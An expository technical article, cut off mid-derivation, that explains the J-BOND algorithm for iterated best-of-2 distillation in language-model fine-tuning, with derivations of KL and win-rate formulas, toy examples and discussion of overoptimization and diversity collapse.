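# Iterated best-of-2 distillation with a moving anchor: the J-BOND algorithm

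## Best-of-n sampling and the problem of choosing n

J-BOND is an algorithm for fine-tuning large language models so that their answers score better by human standards. Google DeepMind introduced it in July 2024. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the practical form of a broader method, best-of-N distillation. The J stands for the Jeffreys divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. During training, a slowly updated copy of the model writes two answers to a prompt, a scoring model picks the better one, and the model in training learns to answer more like it. Because the copy follows the model as it improves, the effects of selection compound. J-BOND builds on best-of-n sampling, an older and much simpler procedure.

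### Drawing several answers and keeping one

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short note thanking a neighbour for watering the plants. The model generates text partly at random, so it can produce many different notes, some better than others. Best-of-n sampling draws n notes, say 16, scores each one and shows the user only the one with the highest score.

The model that writes the notes is the *reference policy*. A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and the reference is usually a model that has already been trained on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. A second network, the *reward model*, produces scores that approximate human judgement, because people can't grade every draft.

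Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built such a reward model for summaries of Reddit posts. Hired labelers compared summaries in pairs, and a language model with an extra output for scoring each summary learned to predict their choices from the difference between the two scores. The researchers released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Human judgments were somewhat inconsistent, with labelers agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreeing with one another 73% of the time.

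Even a small n helps. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports a significant gain in human preference from best-of-4. However, generating n answers takes about n times as much compute as generating one, and this applies to every question. *Distillation* avoids this by training a policy so that a single sample from it resembles the output of the more compute-intensive procedure. The extra compute is used during training, and each question then needs only one sample.

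There is a case for using best-of-n sampling directly instead of distilling it. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that best-of-n needs no training of the language model, and that when human preferences change, an operator only has to update the reward model. A distilled policy has to be trained again. Whether distillation is worthwhile presumably depends on how heavily the model is used. If it answers millions of prompts between updates, distillation can save more compute at inference than the training run used, but a research prototype would never answer enough prompts for that.

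### The distribution that best-of-n produces

Distillation needs a target, and best-of-n has an unusually tidy one. Define the *quantile* p(y) of a response y as the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no better than y. Assume for now that rewards are continuous, so that ties and repeated responses never occur. The quantile of a random draw is then uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls at or below some level τ only if all n of them do, which happens with probability τⁿ. Differentiating gives a density of nτⁿ⁻¹, and so

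$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\cdot n\cdot p(y)^{\,n-1}.$$

Best-of-n sampling reweights the reference probabilities by reward rank. With n = 2, the best response becomes twice as likely, a median one keeps its original probability, and one at the 10th percentile becomes a fifth as likely. With n = 16, the best response becomes sixteen times as likely, the median one is 2,048 times less likely, and only responses above roughly the 83rd percentile gain probability. The weights depend only on rank, so any reward model that ranks the responses in the same order gives the same distribution, whatever the size of its scores.

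In practice, models sometimes generate the same response more than once. Theorem 1 of Sessa and colleagues accounts for this by replacing the factor n with a correction that ranges from 1, for the worst response, up to n, for good responses that rarely recur.

Two numbers summarise how far best-of-n has moved from the reference. One is the *win rate*, the probability that a best-of-n response outscores a fresh draw from the reference policy. Imagine n + 1 draws, with n of them going to best-of-n and the last one to the reference. Each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so best-of-n wins with probability

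$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The other is the *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its old one, over responses from the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Putting the density above into that definition gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 2, the win rate is 2/3, or 66.7%, and the KL divergence is 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 nats. For n = 16, the win rate is 16/17, or 94.1%, and the KL divergence is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. Most of the gain in win rate comes at small n, while the KL divergence keeps growing with the logarithm of n. Both win rates are based on the reward model that selects the samples, and people might judge the samples differently.

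Researchers long treated the KL formula as exact. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, and that n/(n+1) is only an upper bound on the win rate. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good output every time, so the true KL never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The win rate levels off at 75%, because half of the comparisons end in a tie, which counts as half a win.

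This matters for prompts with one obvious answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already loose at n around 20 with Google's Gemma 9B model. Both formulas are close to the true values when n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice, which is a fair assumption for a thank-you note or most other open-ended writing.

KL is also limited as a way to compare methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n does for a comparable amount of optimization. A policy that imitates best-of-16 imperfectly may therefore be more than 1.835 nats from the reference, so we can't infer which n it has reached from its KL alone.

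### Two directions of imitation

Training a policy π towards the best-of-n distribution requires a measure of the difference between the two to minimize. KL divergence can be used, but it is asymmetric, and its two directions lead to quite different training procedures.

*Forward KL* averages over responses from the target, so in practice minimizing it means supervised fine-tuning on the winners of best-of-n sampling. Llama 2 had already been fine-tuned this way. Forward KL is large when the policy gives low probability to responses the target produces, so minimizing it tends to make the policy cover the whole target. This can leave too much probability on responses the target rarely produces.

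*Backward KL* averages over the policy's own responses. The policy writes something, and training then makes that response more or less likely according to how it would have fared under best-of-n. With the continuous formula from above, the backward divergence works out as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln p(y)] - \ln n.$$

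Minimising this is equivalent to maximising the average log quantile minus 1/(n−1) times the KL divergence from the reference. This objective has the standard form used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, with ln p(y) as the reward and the KL term as the penalty for drifting from the reference.

The logarithm makes this reward lopsided. A response at the 1st percentile gets −4.6, a median one −0.69 and one at the 99th percentile −0.01, so the policy gains much more by avoiding bad responses than by improving good ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this, together with the reward's insensitivity to the scale of the scores, makes the method less prone to reward hacking than standard reinforcement learning. They may be right, but any mistakes in the reward model's ranking still carry over to the log quantile.

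The danger with backward KL is narrowness. A policy can keep it low by producing a few responses that the target likes and forgetting the rest. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), a parallel method, nevertheless uses backward KL alone. Sessa and colleagues mix the two directions in the *Jeffreys divergence*:

$$J_\beta = (1-\beta)\cdot\text{forward KL} + \beta\cdot\text{backward KL},$$

where β lies between 0 and 1. They compared β = 0, 0.5 and 1 on a news-summarization task with a T5 model, an older and smaller kind of language model, using targets of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16. The even mixture brought both divergences down. It also raised the policy's quantiles about as well as pure backward KL did, whereas pure forward KL lagged behind. That is decent evidence for mixing, though it comes from a single task and three values of β.

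### Overoptimization

A reward model is a proxy for the *true reward*, such as what people would think of an answer after reading it carefully. *Overoptimization* means increasing the proxy reward past the point where the true reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues observed it with human judges. Light optimization against an early reward model improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labelers' preferences. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized model earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward itself is faulty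 and may favour long, confident answers that are unhelpful. Selection exposes this fault because, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes, a reward model can be accurate on typical outputs of the reference policy and still be wrong on typical outputs of best-of-n.

### Three difficulties of choosing n

Sessa and colleagues give three reasons against fixing a large n in advance, say 64 or 256, and distilling the best-of-n distribution directly.

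A large n can lead to overoptimization because the weight on the KL penalty for drifting from the reference policy is 1/(n−1), which falls from 1 at n = 2 to 1/15 at n = 16. The choice of n therefore determines how strongly the policy optimizes the proxy reward, and the right strength depends on errors in the reward model that the developer hasn't seen yet.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses how accuracy changes with n on questions with checkable answers. It models best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect responses. Accuracy keeps rising with n under some reward models, but under others incorrect responses can take over the top ranks, for instance when scores follow a bell curve and those of the incorrect responses vary widely. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through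 the Smoothing Lens* that selecting a response at random, with odds that favour high scores, helps most when the proxy reward is poor. Someone who runs best-of-n at inference time can lower n after noticing a problem, but distillation builds the choice of n into the weights, so correcting it requires another training run.

A larger n also amplifies errors in the quantile p(y), which has to be estimated. The simple method is to draw responses from the reference policy and compute the fraction that score no better than y. Sessa and colleagues used 16 draws per prompt in their summarization experiments. With 16 draws, the estimate for a response whose true quantile is 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.075, so an estimate of 0.95 would be common. The target probability contains p(y) raised to the power n−1, so this error inflates that factor by under 6% when n = 2, more than doubles it when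 n = 16, and multiplies it by about 30 when n = 64. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* faces a related problem, because the logarithm of a sampled quantile is a biased estimate of the true logarithm, and the bias shrinks only as the number of samples rises.

The last difficulty is that forward KL needs samples from the target, and each one requires n generations from the reference policy and n scores from the reward model. At n = 256, training on one selected response means generating 256 and discarding 255 for every prompt in every batch. Sessa and colleagues call this prohibitive for large n, so they keep n at 2 and repeat the distillation from the improved model.

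## How repeated best-of-2 compounds, and where it ends

A single round of best-of-2 is weak selection, but repeated rounds compound into strong selection because each one selects from a policy that earlier rounds have already improved.

### Why the rounds multiply

If a policy behaves exactly like best-of-m sampling from the reference, then best-of-n sampling from that policy is equivalent to best-of-nm sampling from the reference. Each of the n draws is the best of m reference responses, so the best of those draws is the best of all nm responses. The quantiles give the same result. A best-of-m draw falls at or below quantile level τ of the reference with probability τᵐ, so all n draws do so with probability (τᵐ)ⁿ = τⁿᵐ.

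Sessa and colleagues turn this identity into a training method. An *anchor*, which starts as a copy of the reference policy, supplies the best-of-2 responses that the policy learns to imitate. One complete distillation of the anchor's best-of-2 is a *round*, and the improved policy then serves as the next anchor. The *effective n* of a policy is the n for which best-of-n sampling from the reference would match it. A perfect round doubles effective n, so M perfect rounds give 2ᴹ. Putting that into the earlier formulas for the KL divergence and the win rate gives:

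| Perfect rounds M | Effective n | KL from the reference (nats) | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.50 | 97.0% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

Round M adds ln 2 − 2⁻ᴹ nats of KL. That is 0.19 for the first round, 0.44 for the second and 0.57 for the third, and from the sixth round on the increase stays within 0.02 of 0.69. The win rate is already close to its maximum by then, so it is a poor measure of how far a long run has moved the policy.

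Each round moves the policy only 0.19 nats from its anchor, but the KL from the reference grows by 0.69 nats, because KL divergences don't simply add up along a path. The KL from the reference is the sum of the 0.19 nats between policy and anchor and the average log ratio between anchor and reference, taken over the *new* policy's responses. The new policy more often writes the responses that the anchor had already made more likely, which raises that average by almost half a nat. A developer who monitors only the distance to the anchor would see the same small step every round and miss the growing distance from the reference.

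### What the identity assumes

The tournament argument holds only if each round copies the anchor's best-of-2 distribution exactly. A neural network trained on a finite number of samples won't match it exactly, and the shortfalls compound across rounds. If each round multiplied effective n by 1.8 instead of 2, ten rounds would reach about 357 instead of 1,024.

Copying errors can also change which responses survive. *No Model Required* (2026), a work on filtering training text, recounts a finding by Shumailov and colleagues that models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose the tails of the distribution. This happens without any selection. In repeated best-of-2, poor copying might therefore remove an unusual but excellent response before selection can favour it.

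The identity also requires the reward model to stay fixed. Suppose a developer notices after five rounds that the reward model favours long thank-you notes, and replaces it with a better one. The first five rounds used the old ranking and later rounds use the new one, so the final policy isn't best-of-n under either. Switching may still be sensible, but effective n no longer describes the result. The process is more complicated when the ranking changes in response to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which users' preferences shift along with the model they help train, and finds that this changes where the loop can settle.

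Finally, the responses need a strict ranking. Sessa and colleagues assume one and allow any fixed order to break ties. Breaking ties at random would also work, since it leaves the relative probabilities of equally scored responses unchanged. The assumption matters more if a judge compares responses in pairs without scoring them. Such a judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then the winner of a tournament depends on how the responses are paired. A reward model that gives each response a single number can't produce such a cycle.

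### Iterative BOND on news summaries

The direct implementation of the identity is *iterative BOND*, which replaces the anchor at fixed intervals:

1. Copy the reference policy into both the policy and the anchor.
2. Train the policy for a set number of steps towards the anchor's best-of-n, with a small n such as 2.
3. Copy the current policy into the anchor and return to step 2.

Nobody has to choose a final n in advance. The developer chooses when to stop, and can look at intermediate policies before deciding.

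Sessa and colleagues tested the method in the same news-summarization set-up as their comparison of divergences, with a T5 policy and the even Jeffreys mixture. The articles came from XSum, a dataset for very short summaries, and the reward came from another T5 model, which scores entailment, meaning whether the article supports the summary's claims. In two iterative runs, one with n = 2 and one with n = 4, they replaced the anchor every 1,000 steps. The comparison runs distilled a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 of the original reference.

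With a fixed target, the average reward and average log quantile both levelled off early, and sooner for smaller N. Both iterative runs kept improving, and the run with n = 4 improved faster than the one with n = 2.

The identity predicts this result. The average log quantile of perfect best-of-N is −1/N, so the three fixed targets have ceilings of −0.25, −0.125 and −0.0625. A policy has nothing further to learn once it matches a fixed target, but an iterative run has no such ceiling. If every 1,000 steps amounted to a perfect round, the run with n = 2 would reach the best-of-4 ceiling after 2,000 steps and the best-of-16 ceiling after 4,000, and the run with n = 4 would need half as long. Sessa and colleagues report how the runs rank but don't convert their curves into effective n, so the experiment supports compounding but doesn't show that each round came close to doubling effective n.

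The iterative and fixed runs had essentially the same trade-off between log quantile and KL divergence from the reference, so iteration didn't give more reward per nat of KL. The identity explains this too, because a policy trained with M rounds of best-of-2 should lie on the same curve as one that imitates best-of-2ᴹ directly. Iteration helps in practice because it keeps n small at every step and moves the policy away from the reference gradually.

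This is good evidence that the basic idea works, but it comes from one task and one small model. The reward on the graph is also the same entailment score that the runs were optimizing, so it could rise steadily even if people would like the summaries less and less.

### Four responses over five rounds

A toy example shows what happens to individual responses. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, in rising order of proxy reward, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The best of n draws is no better than C if all n draws are, which happens with probability 0.9ⁿ. It is no better than B with probability 0.7ⁿ and is A with probability 0.4ⁿ. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of each response, on the assumption that every round is perfect:

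| Round | Effective n | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

The early rounds mostly remove bad responses. A loses more than half its probability in the first round, and B, C and D all gain. Later rounds remove good responses such as C, the second-best, which more than doubles its share by round 2 but is nearly gone by round 5. Selection depends only on rank, so C disappears even if its score is just slightly below D's.

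The last column gives the *entropy*, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. An entropy of 1.28 nats corresponds to about 3.6 equally likely responses, and 0.15 nats to about 1.2. Oddly, the entropy rises in the first round. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), a work on reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, gives a formula that explains the bump. It covers policies that multiply the reference probabilities by exp(τf), where f is a reward and τ sets the strength of the selection:

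$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = -\mathrm{Cov}(f, \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \tau\,\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The covariance and variance are those of the current policy. Best-of-n has this form when repeated responses are rare, with f equal to the log quantile and τ equal to n − 1. At the start τ is zero, so only the covariance matters. It is negative here because the better responses are less likely, so moving probability towards them evens out the distribution at first. As τ grows, the variance term outweighs the covariance term and the entropy falls. A developer who finds diversity slightly up after one or two rounds therefore can't assume it will stay up.

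In this example, the KL formula gives 2.50 nats at n = 32, but the actual divergence of the round-5 policy is 2.13. The actual divergence can never exceed −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats, which is the divergence of a policy that always answers D. This agrees with the result of Beirami and colleagues that the formula is only an upper bound.

Real prompts have far more than four possible responses, so the final stage takes longer to arrive, but it is quick once it does. Suppose the reference generates the top-scoring response once in a million draws. Under perfect distillation, that response's share is only 0.1% after ten rounds, but 65% after twenty and over 99.9% after twenty-three. A real run might never reach this stage, because it would be unlikely to sample that exact response even once in the early rounds. It would have to learn from similar responses that it does sample, so a high-scoring style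 or opening phrase would probably spread long before any single response took over.

### The limit of endless repetition

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Faster WIND* that if iterated best-of-n runs forever, the policy converges to an equilibrium of a game. Their Theorem 1 covers both the version that only repeats best-of-n and the version that mixes the original reference back in at every round.

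In the game, two players each choose a policy. A player's payoff for a response is the logarithm of the probability that it scores at least as well as a response from the other player's policy. The payoff may also include a penalty, with weight c, for KL divergence from the reference. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. The game is a way to characterise the limit, and it isn't played during training. Yang and colleagues also use it to design an algorithm that needs less compute.

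With pure repetition (c = 0), the compounding identity implies that the policy after T rounds is best-of-nᵀ of the reference. Any response below the top reward has a quantile under 1, so its probability goes to zero as that quantile is raised to ever larger powers. The limit is the reference policy restricted to the responses with the highest proxy reward, whose quantile is exactly 1. If two thank-you notes tie for the top score and the reference writes one three times as often as the other, the limiting policy does the same. No other policy can beat the limiting policy on proxy reward more than half the time, counting ties as half a win.

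Yang and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with 20 prompts, 100 possible responses per prompt and random rewards. Repeated best-of-n approached the predicted limit. The theorem requires the reference to give every response a nonzero probability. It applies to exact distributions, so it doesn't establish whether a neural network would approach the limit, or how fast.

The version with mixing multiplies powers of three policies and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. For n = 2, with a step size s between 0 and 1, the update is

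$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \left(\text{best-of-2 of } \pi_t\right)^{\frac{s}{1+cs}} \cdot \pi_t^{\frac{1-s}{1+cs}} \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\frac{cs}{1+cs}}.$$

The last factor pulls the policy back towards the reference in every round. For any c above zero, the limit satisfies

$$\pi_\infty(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\cdot p_\infty(y)^{1/c},$$

where p∞(y) is the quantile of y among the limiting policy's own responses. Bad responses become rarer but don't vanish, and a larger c keeps the policy closer to where it began.

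If we assume continuous rewards, we can translate c into effective n. Each update then turns one best-of-k policy into another, where k needn't be a whole number, and k stops changing at c/(c−1). Effective n therefore settles at 2 when c = 2, at 3 when c = 1.5, and at 11 when c = 1.1. When c is 1 or less, the pull of the reference is too weak to stop the growth, and effective n rises until the policy produces only a few top responses, at which point the assumption of continuous rewards fails. Yang and colleagues' theorem still guarantees a regularized limit there, because it assumes a finite set of responses, but that limit may be heavily concentrated, so mixing in a little of the reference may not restrain the policy much.

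### Which case J-BOND resembles

J-BOND uses the reference policy only as a starting point. It trains the policy to imitate the anchor's best-of-2 distribution, and the KL penalties measure the policy's distance from the anchor. The anchor is a running average of the policy's weights, so the influence of earlier policies, including the reference, fades as training goes on.

The closest match in Yang and colleagues' update is c = 0 with a step size s below 1, which mixes the best-of-2 policy with the current one and leaves out the reference. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this combination, because its first case requires a full step to the best-of-n policy and its second requires c > 0.

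With exact distributions and c = 0, each update multiplies effective n by 1 + s instead of 2, again assuming continuous rewards. For a finite set of responses, the odds of any lower-scoring response against a top one shrink by at least a fixed factor every round, so they go to zero. The idealised process therefore takes smaller steps than pure repetition but also ends on the proxy's top responses.

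J-BOND differs from this ideal in ways that such arguments don't cover. It averages network weights, which isn't the same as multiplying powers of probabilities, and it moves the anchor before the policy has finished learning the current target. The limit of pure repetition is best seen as the direction in which J-BOND moves the policy. In a real run, the policy is kept from reaching that limit mostly by the decision to stop training.

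### What happens to diversity

As the policy converges to the top responses, it loses variety because the target itself narrows each round. The forward KL in the Jeffreys mixture helps the policy cover all of its current target, but it can't prevent this narrowing. Even a policy that copied every target perfectly would lose variety at the rate shown in the four-response table.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when people pick their favourite AI-generated images and later models train on the picks. A user sees K images and chooses one at random, with odds that rise exponentially with its reward. The next model trains only on chosen images, and the process repeats. They proved that the average reward approaches the maximum, its variance vanishes, and the model converges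 to the original distribution restricted to the highest-reward images. Yang and colleagues found the same limit for a selector that always picks the winner, so noisy choices don't prevent the collapse.

The way responses are selected affects how quickly the equivalent KL penalty weakens. With very large K, Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds are equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. For M perfect rounds of best-of-2, the weight is 1/(2ᴹ − 1). After ten rounds, the first weight is 1/10 and the second is 1/1,023. The weights aren't directly comparable because the two rewards have different scales, but the first falls more slowly with each round, while the second roughly halves. The difference arises because best-of-2 ranks responses against the current policy, so a response that was excellent in round 1 may be average by round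 5.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images, and simulated choices kept 2,500 of them for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the output. A second reward measured the classifier's confidence in its answer, whichever class it chose, and was designed to favour no class. The class proportions still grew steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Similarly, a text reward model's slight preference for a certain tone or format could have little effect in one round of best-of-2 but a larger effect with every further round.

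Putting original data back into the training mixture helps a great deal. When two thirds of the mixture was real images, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. Choosing among K candidates multiplies a probability by at most K. If K = 2 and two thirds of every round's data comes from the reference, no response can become more than twice as likely as it was originally, however many rounds follow. The KL divergence therefore stays below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is just above the 0.64 nats of best-of-4. The guarantee weakens as the reference share falls and disappears at one half. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) adds that a limited amount of real data fails to protect the model when someone manipulates the choices, so the remedy requires enough original data and a reasonably honest selector.

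If the reference spread its probability evenly over a huge number of responses, the entropy lost through J-BOND would equal the KL divergence. Ten perfect rounds would then reduce the entropy by 5.93 nats, which cuts the effective number of responses by a factor of about 380. A thank-you note with billions of possible wordings would still have millions left, but those could all say the same thing.

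Measurements on language models suggest that this is the main concern. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed models through successive training stages and measured how many distinct meanings their answers contained. The average fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 per prompt, and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, 16 answers ended up with an average of only 1.3 distinct meanings. Diversity of wording stayed stable or even rose. In one family of models, the steepest losses came on questions where people's values differ, and followed training on the outputs of two teacher models. These figures therefore don't estimate the effect of repeated best-of-2, but they show that counting different words or phrases can miss the collapse entirely.

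*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* describes a similar case, in which entropy over solution strategies fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while entropy over tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time, rose from 6.85 to 7.27. When running many rounds, it would be useful to compare the meanings of several answers to the same prompt.

Variety matters little for a factual question that a user asks once, but brainstorming depends on it. It also matters if someone later applies best-of-n to the trained policy, since selecting among near-identical answers achieves little. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes an alternative for that situation, which keeps best-of-n at inference time and trains the policy so that the selected answer is good. Only one of the n samples then has to succeed, so the others can differ, but every question again requires n generations.

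## One training step of J-BOND

Sessa and colleagues give one training step of J-BOND in pseudocode as their Algorithm 2. For every prompt in a batch:

1. The policy writes one response and the anchor writes two.
2. The reward model scores all three.
3. The better anchor response becomes an example for the policy to imitate.
4. The policy's own response receives a penalty if it scored below both anchor responses, and no penalty otherwise.

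An optimizer then averages the resulting gradients over the batch and updates the policy's weights, and the anchor moves slightly towards the new policy.

### One prompt with two possible outcomes

In the thank-you note example, the anchor's two notes might score 2.0 and 3.1. The policy's note might score 1.2 and lose to both, or 2.4 and beat one. The step also needs two other numbers, which are invented, as are the scores. The first is the log ratio, ln π(y) − ln π_anchor(y), which compares how likely the policy and the anchor are to write the policy's note. Here it is 0.30, so the policy is about 35% more likely than the anchor to write that note. The second is a baseline of −0.90, the average return on the rest of the batch.

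| | Policy's note scores 1.2 | Policy's note scores 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor scores | 2.0 and 3.1 | 2.0 and 3.1 |
| Reward | −2.77 | 0 |
| Return (reward minus log ratio) | −3.07 | −0.30 |
| Return minus baseline | −2.17 | +0.60 |
| Weight on the policy's note | −1.09 | +0.30 |
| Weight on the better anchor note | +0.50 | +0.50 |

The last two rows assume β = 0.5, which halves both terms. Each weight multiplies the gradient of a note's log-probability, which is the change to the network's parameters that would make that note more likely. J-BOND therefore makes the note that scored 3.1 more likely in both columns. It makes the policy's own note less likely if it scored 1.2 and somewhat more likely if it scored 2.4.

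### Imitating the better anchor response

The weight on the better anchor note comes from the forward KL. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best-of-2}}\,\|\,\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{best-of-2}}}\left[\nabla \ln \pi(y)\right],$$

so reducing it means supervised fine-tuning on the winner, here the 3.1 note.

Sessa and colleagues call their estimates of both KL terms crude. The gradient estimate for the forward KL term is noisy but unbiased, because the better of two anchor responses is an exact sample from the anchor's best-of-2 distribution. It also doesn't require estimating a quantile.

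The score of the policy's note doesn't affect this term. If the policy's note had scored 9.0, J-BOND would still train the policy to imitate the 3.1 note, because the target is the anchor's best-of-2 distribution. A policy that has already gone beyond that target should be pulled back, even though this seems wasteful for a single prompt.

Lambert suggests that supervised fine-tuning may weaken a policy's earlier abilities, because fitting new examples can take probability away from them. Reinforcement learning tends to disturb those abilities less. The risk is probably smaller in J-BOND than with examples written by people, because a recent copy of the policy wrote the winning note.

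### Scoring the policy's own response

The backward KL supplies the weight on the policy's note. Let q(y) be the quantile of a response among the *anchor's* responses. For best-of-n of the anchor, the gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}) = -(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\ln\pi(y)\left(\ln q(y) - \frac{1}{n-1}\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y)}\right)\right].$$

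This has the form of a policy gradient, the standard way to train a model on a reward. Each step samples a response and changes that response's log-probability in proportion to its return. The formula omits the correction for repeated responses, which Sessa and colleagues found had little effect.

With n = 2, both n − 1 and 1/(n − 1) equal 1. The return is then the log quantile minus exactly one times the log ratio, so the KL coefficient follows from the choice of n and isn't a setting to tune. Changing it would change the target. The best policy for a given coefficient multiplies the anchor's probabilities by q raised to the power of one over that coefficient. A coefficient of 1 gives q, which is best-of-2, and a coefficient of 0.5 gives q², which is best-of-3. (One line of the derivation in the paper's appendix divides by n − 1 where it should multiply, but this makes no difference at n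 = 2.)

The difficulty is the log quantile, which J-BOND would have to estimate from two anchor samples. The estimate can only be 0, ½ or 1. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the standard deviation of an estimate from n samples as

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}},$$

which for a median response is 0.35 with two samples and 0.125 with sixteen. The logarithm makes things worse, because an estimate of 0 becomes minus infinity, and a median response would get that estimate a quarter of the time.

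J-BOND therefore replaces the log quantile with a much simpler reward:

$$r_{\text{J-BOND}}(y) = \begin{cases} -\ln 16 & \text{if } y \text{ scores below both anchor responses}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A note that scores 1.9 gets the same −2.77 as one that scores 1.2, because the reward doesn't depend on the margin. Like the log quantile, it is therefore insensitive to the scale of the scores. A note that beats both anchor notes also gets no more reward than one that beats only one. Sessa and colleagues report no gains from also rewarding notes that score between the two anchors.

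The paper is slightly inconsistent about ties. In the main text, a response is penalised only if it scores strictly below both anchor responses, but one formula in the appendix also penalises a tie with the lower one. Ties are rare in open-ended writing, but a policy that has lost most of its variety could write the same response as its anchor. The strict version is safer in that case because it never penalises a response for matching the anchor's.

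### What the baseline does

The baseline is optional in the pseudocode. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the average of ∇ln π(y) over the policy's own responses is zero, but a well-chosen baseline makes individual gradients less noisy. Without one, the 2.4 note in the example would have a weight of −0.15, and J-BOND would make it slightly less likely even though it received no penalty. Over many samples, the much larger penalties on losing notes would correct this by shifting probability to the other notes.

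At the start of training, the policy and the anchor are identical, so each of the three notes is equally likely to be the worst. A third of the policy's notes receive the penalty, the log ratio is zero, and the average return is −0.92. After subtracting that average, penalized notes have −1.85 and the others have +0.92. If the anchor stayed fixed and the policy learned the anchor's best-of-2 distribution perfectly, the share of penalized notes would fall from a third to a sixth. A developer could therefore track this share as an easily computed sign of how far the policy has moved ahead of its anchor.

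Each prompt has only one policy response, so the baseline averages over responses to other prompts. Raw scores would make this a poor comparison because some prompts are easier to answer well. J-BOND mostly avoids this problem because its reward compares each response with the anchor's responses to the same prompt.

### Why the log ratio belongs in the return

Training code often handles KL penalties differently from J-BOND. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of adding a KL penalty while training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. The four ways came from putting each of two KL estimators either in the reward or directly in the loss, the quantity the optimizer minimises.

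Only the plain log ratio in the reward gave unbiased gradients. Training with it was stable, while putting the same log ratio in the loss made training unstable at several penalty strengths. Unbiased gradients also coincided with better results on mathematics and on college-level science questions outside the training data.

J-BOND uses the placement that worked in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used a fixed reference model and rewards from checking final answers, so they support this design choice but don't test the whole algorithm.

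### Where −ln 16 comes from

The size of the penalty comes from matching the log quantile at one point. Call the penalty −a. A response with quantile q scores below a random anchor response with probability 1 − q, and below two independent ones with probability (1 − q)². Its expected reward is therefore −a(1 − q)². Sessa and colleagues chose a so that this equals the log quantile for a median response:

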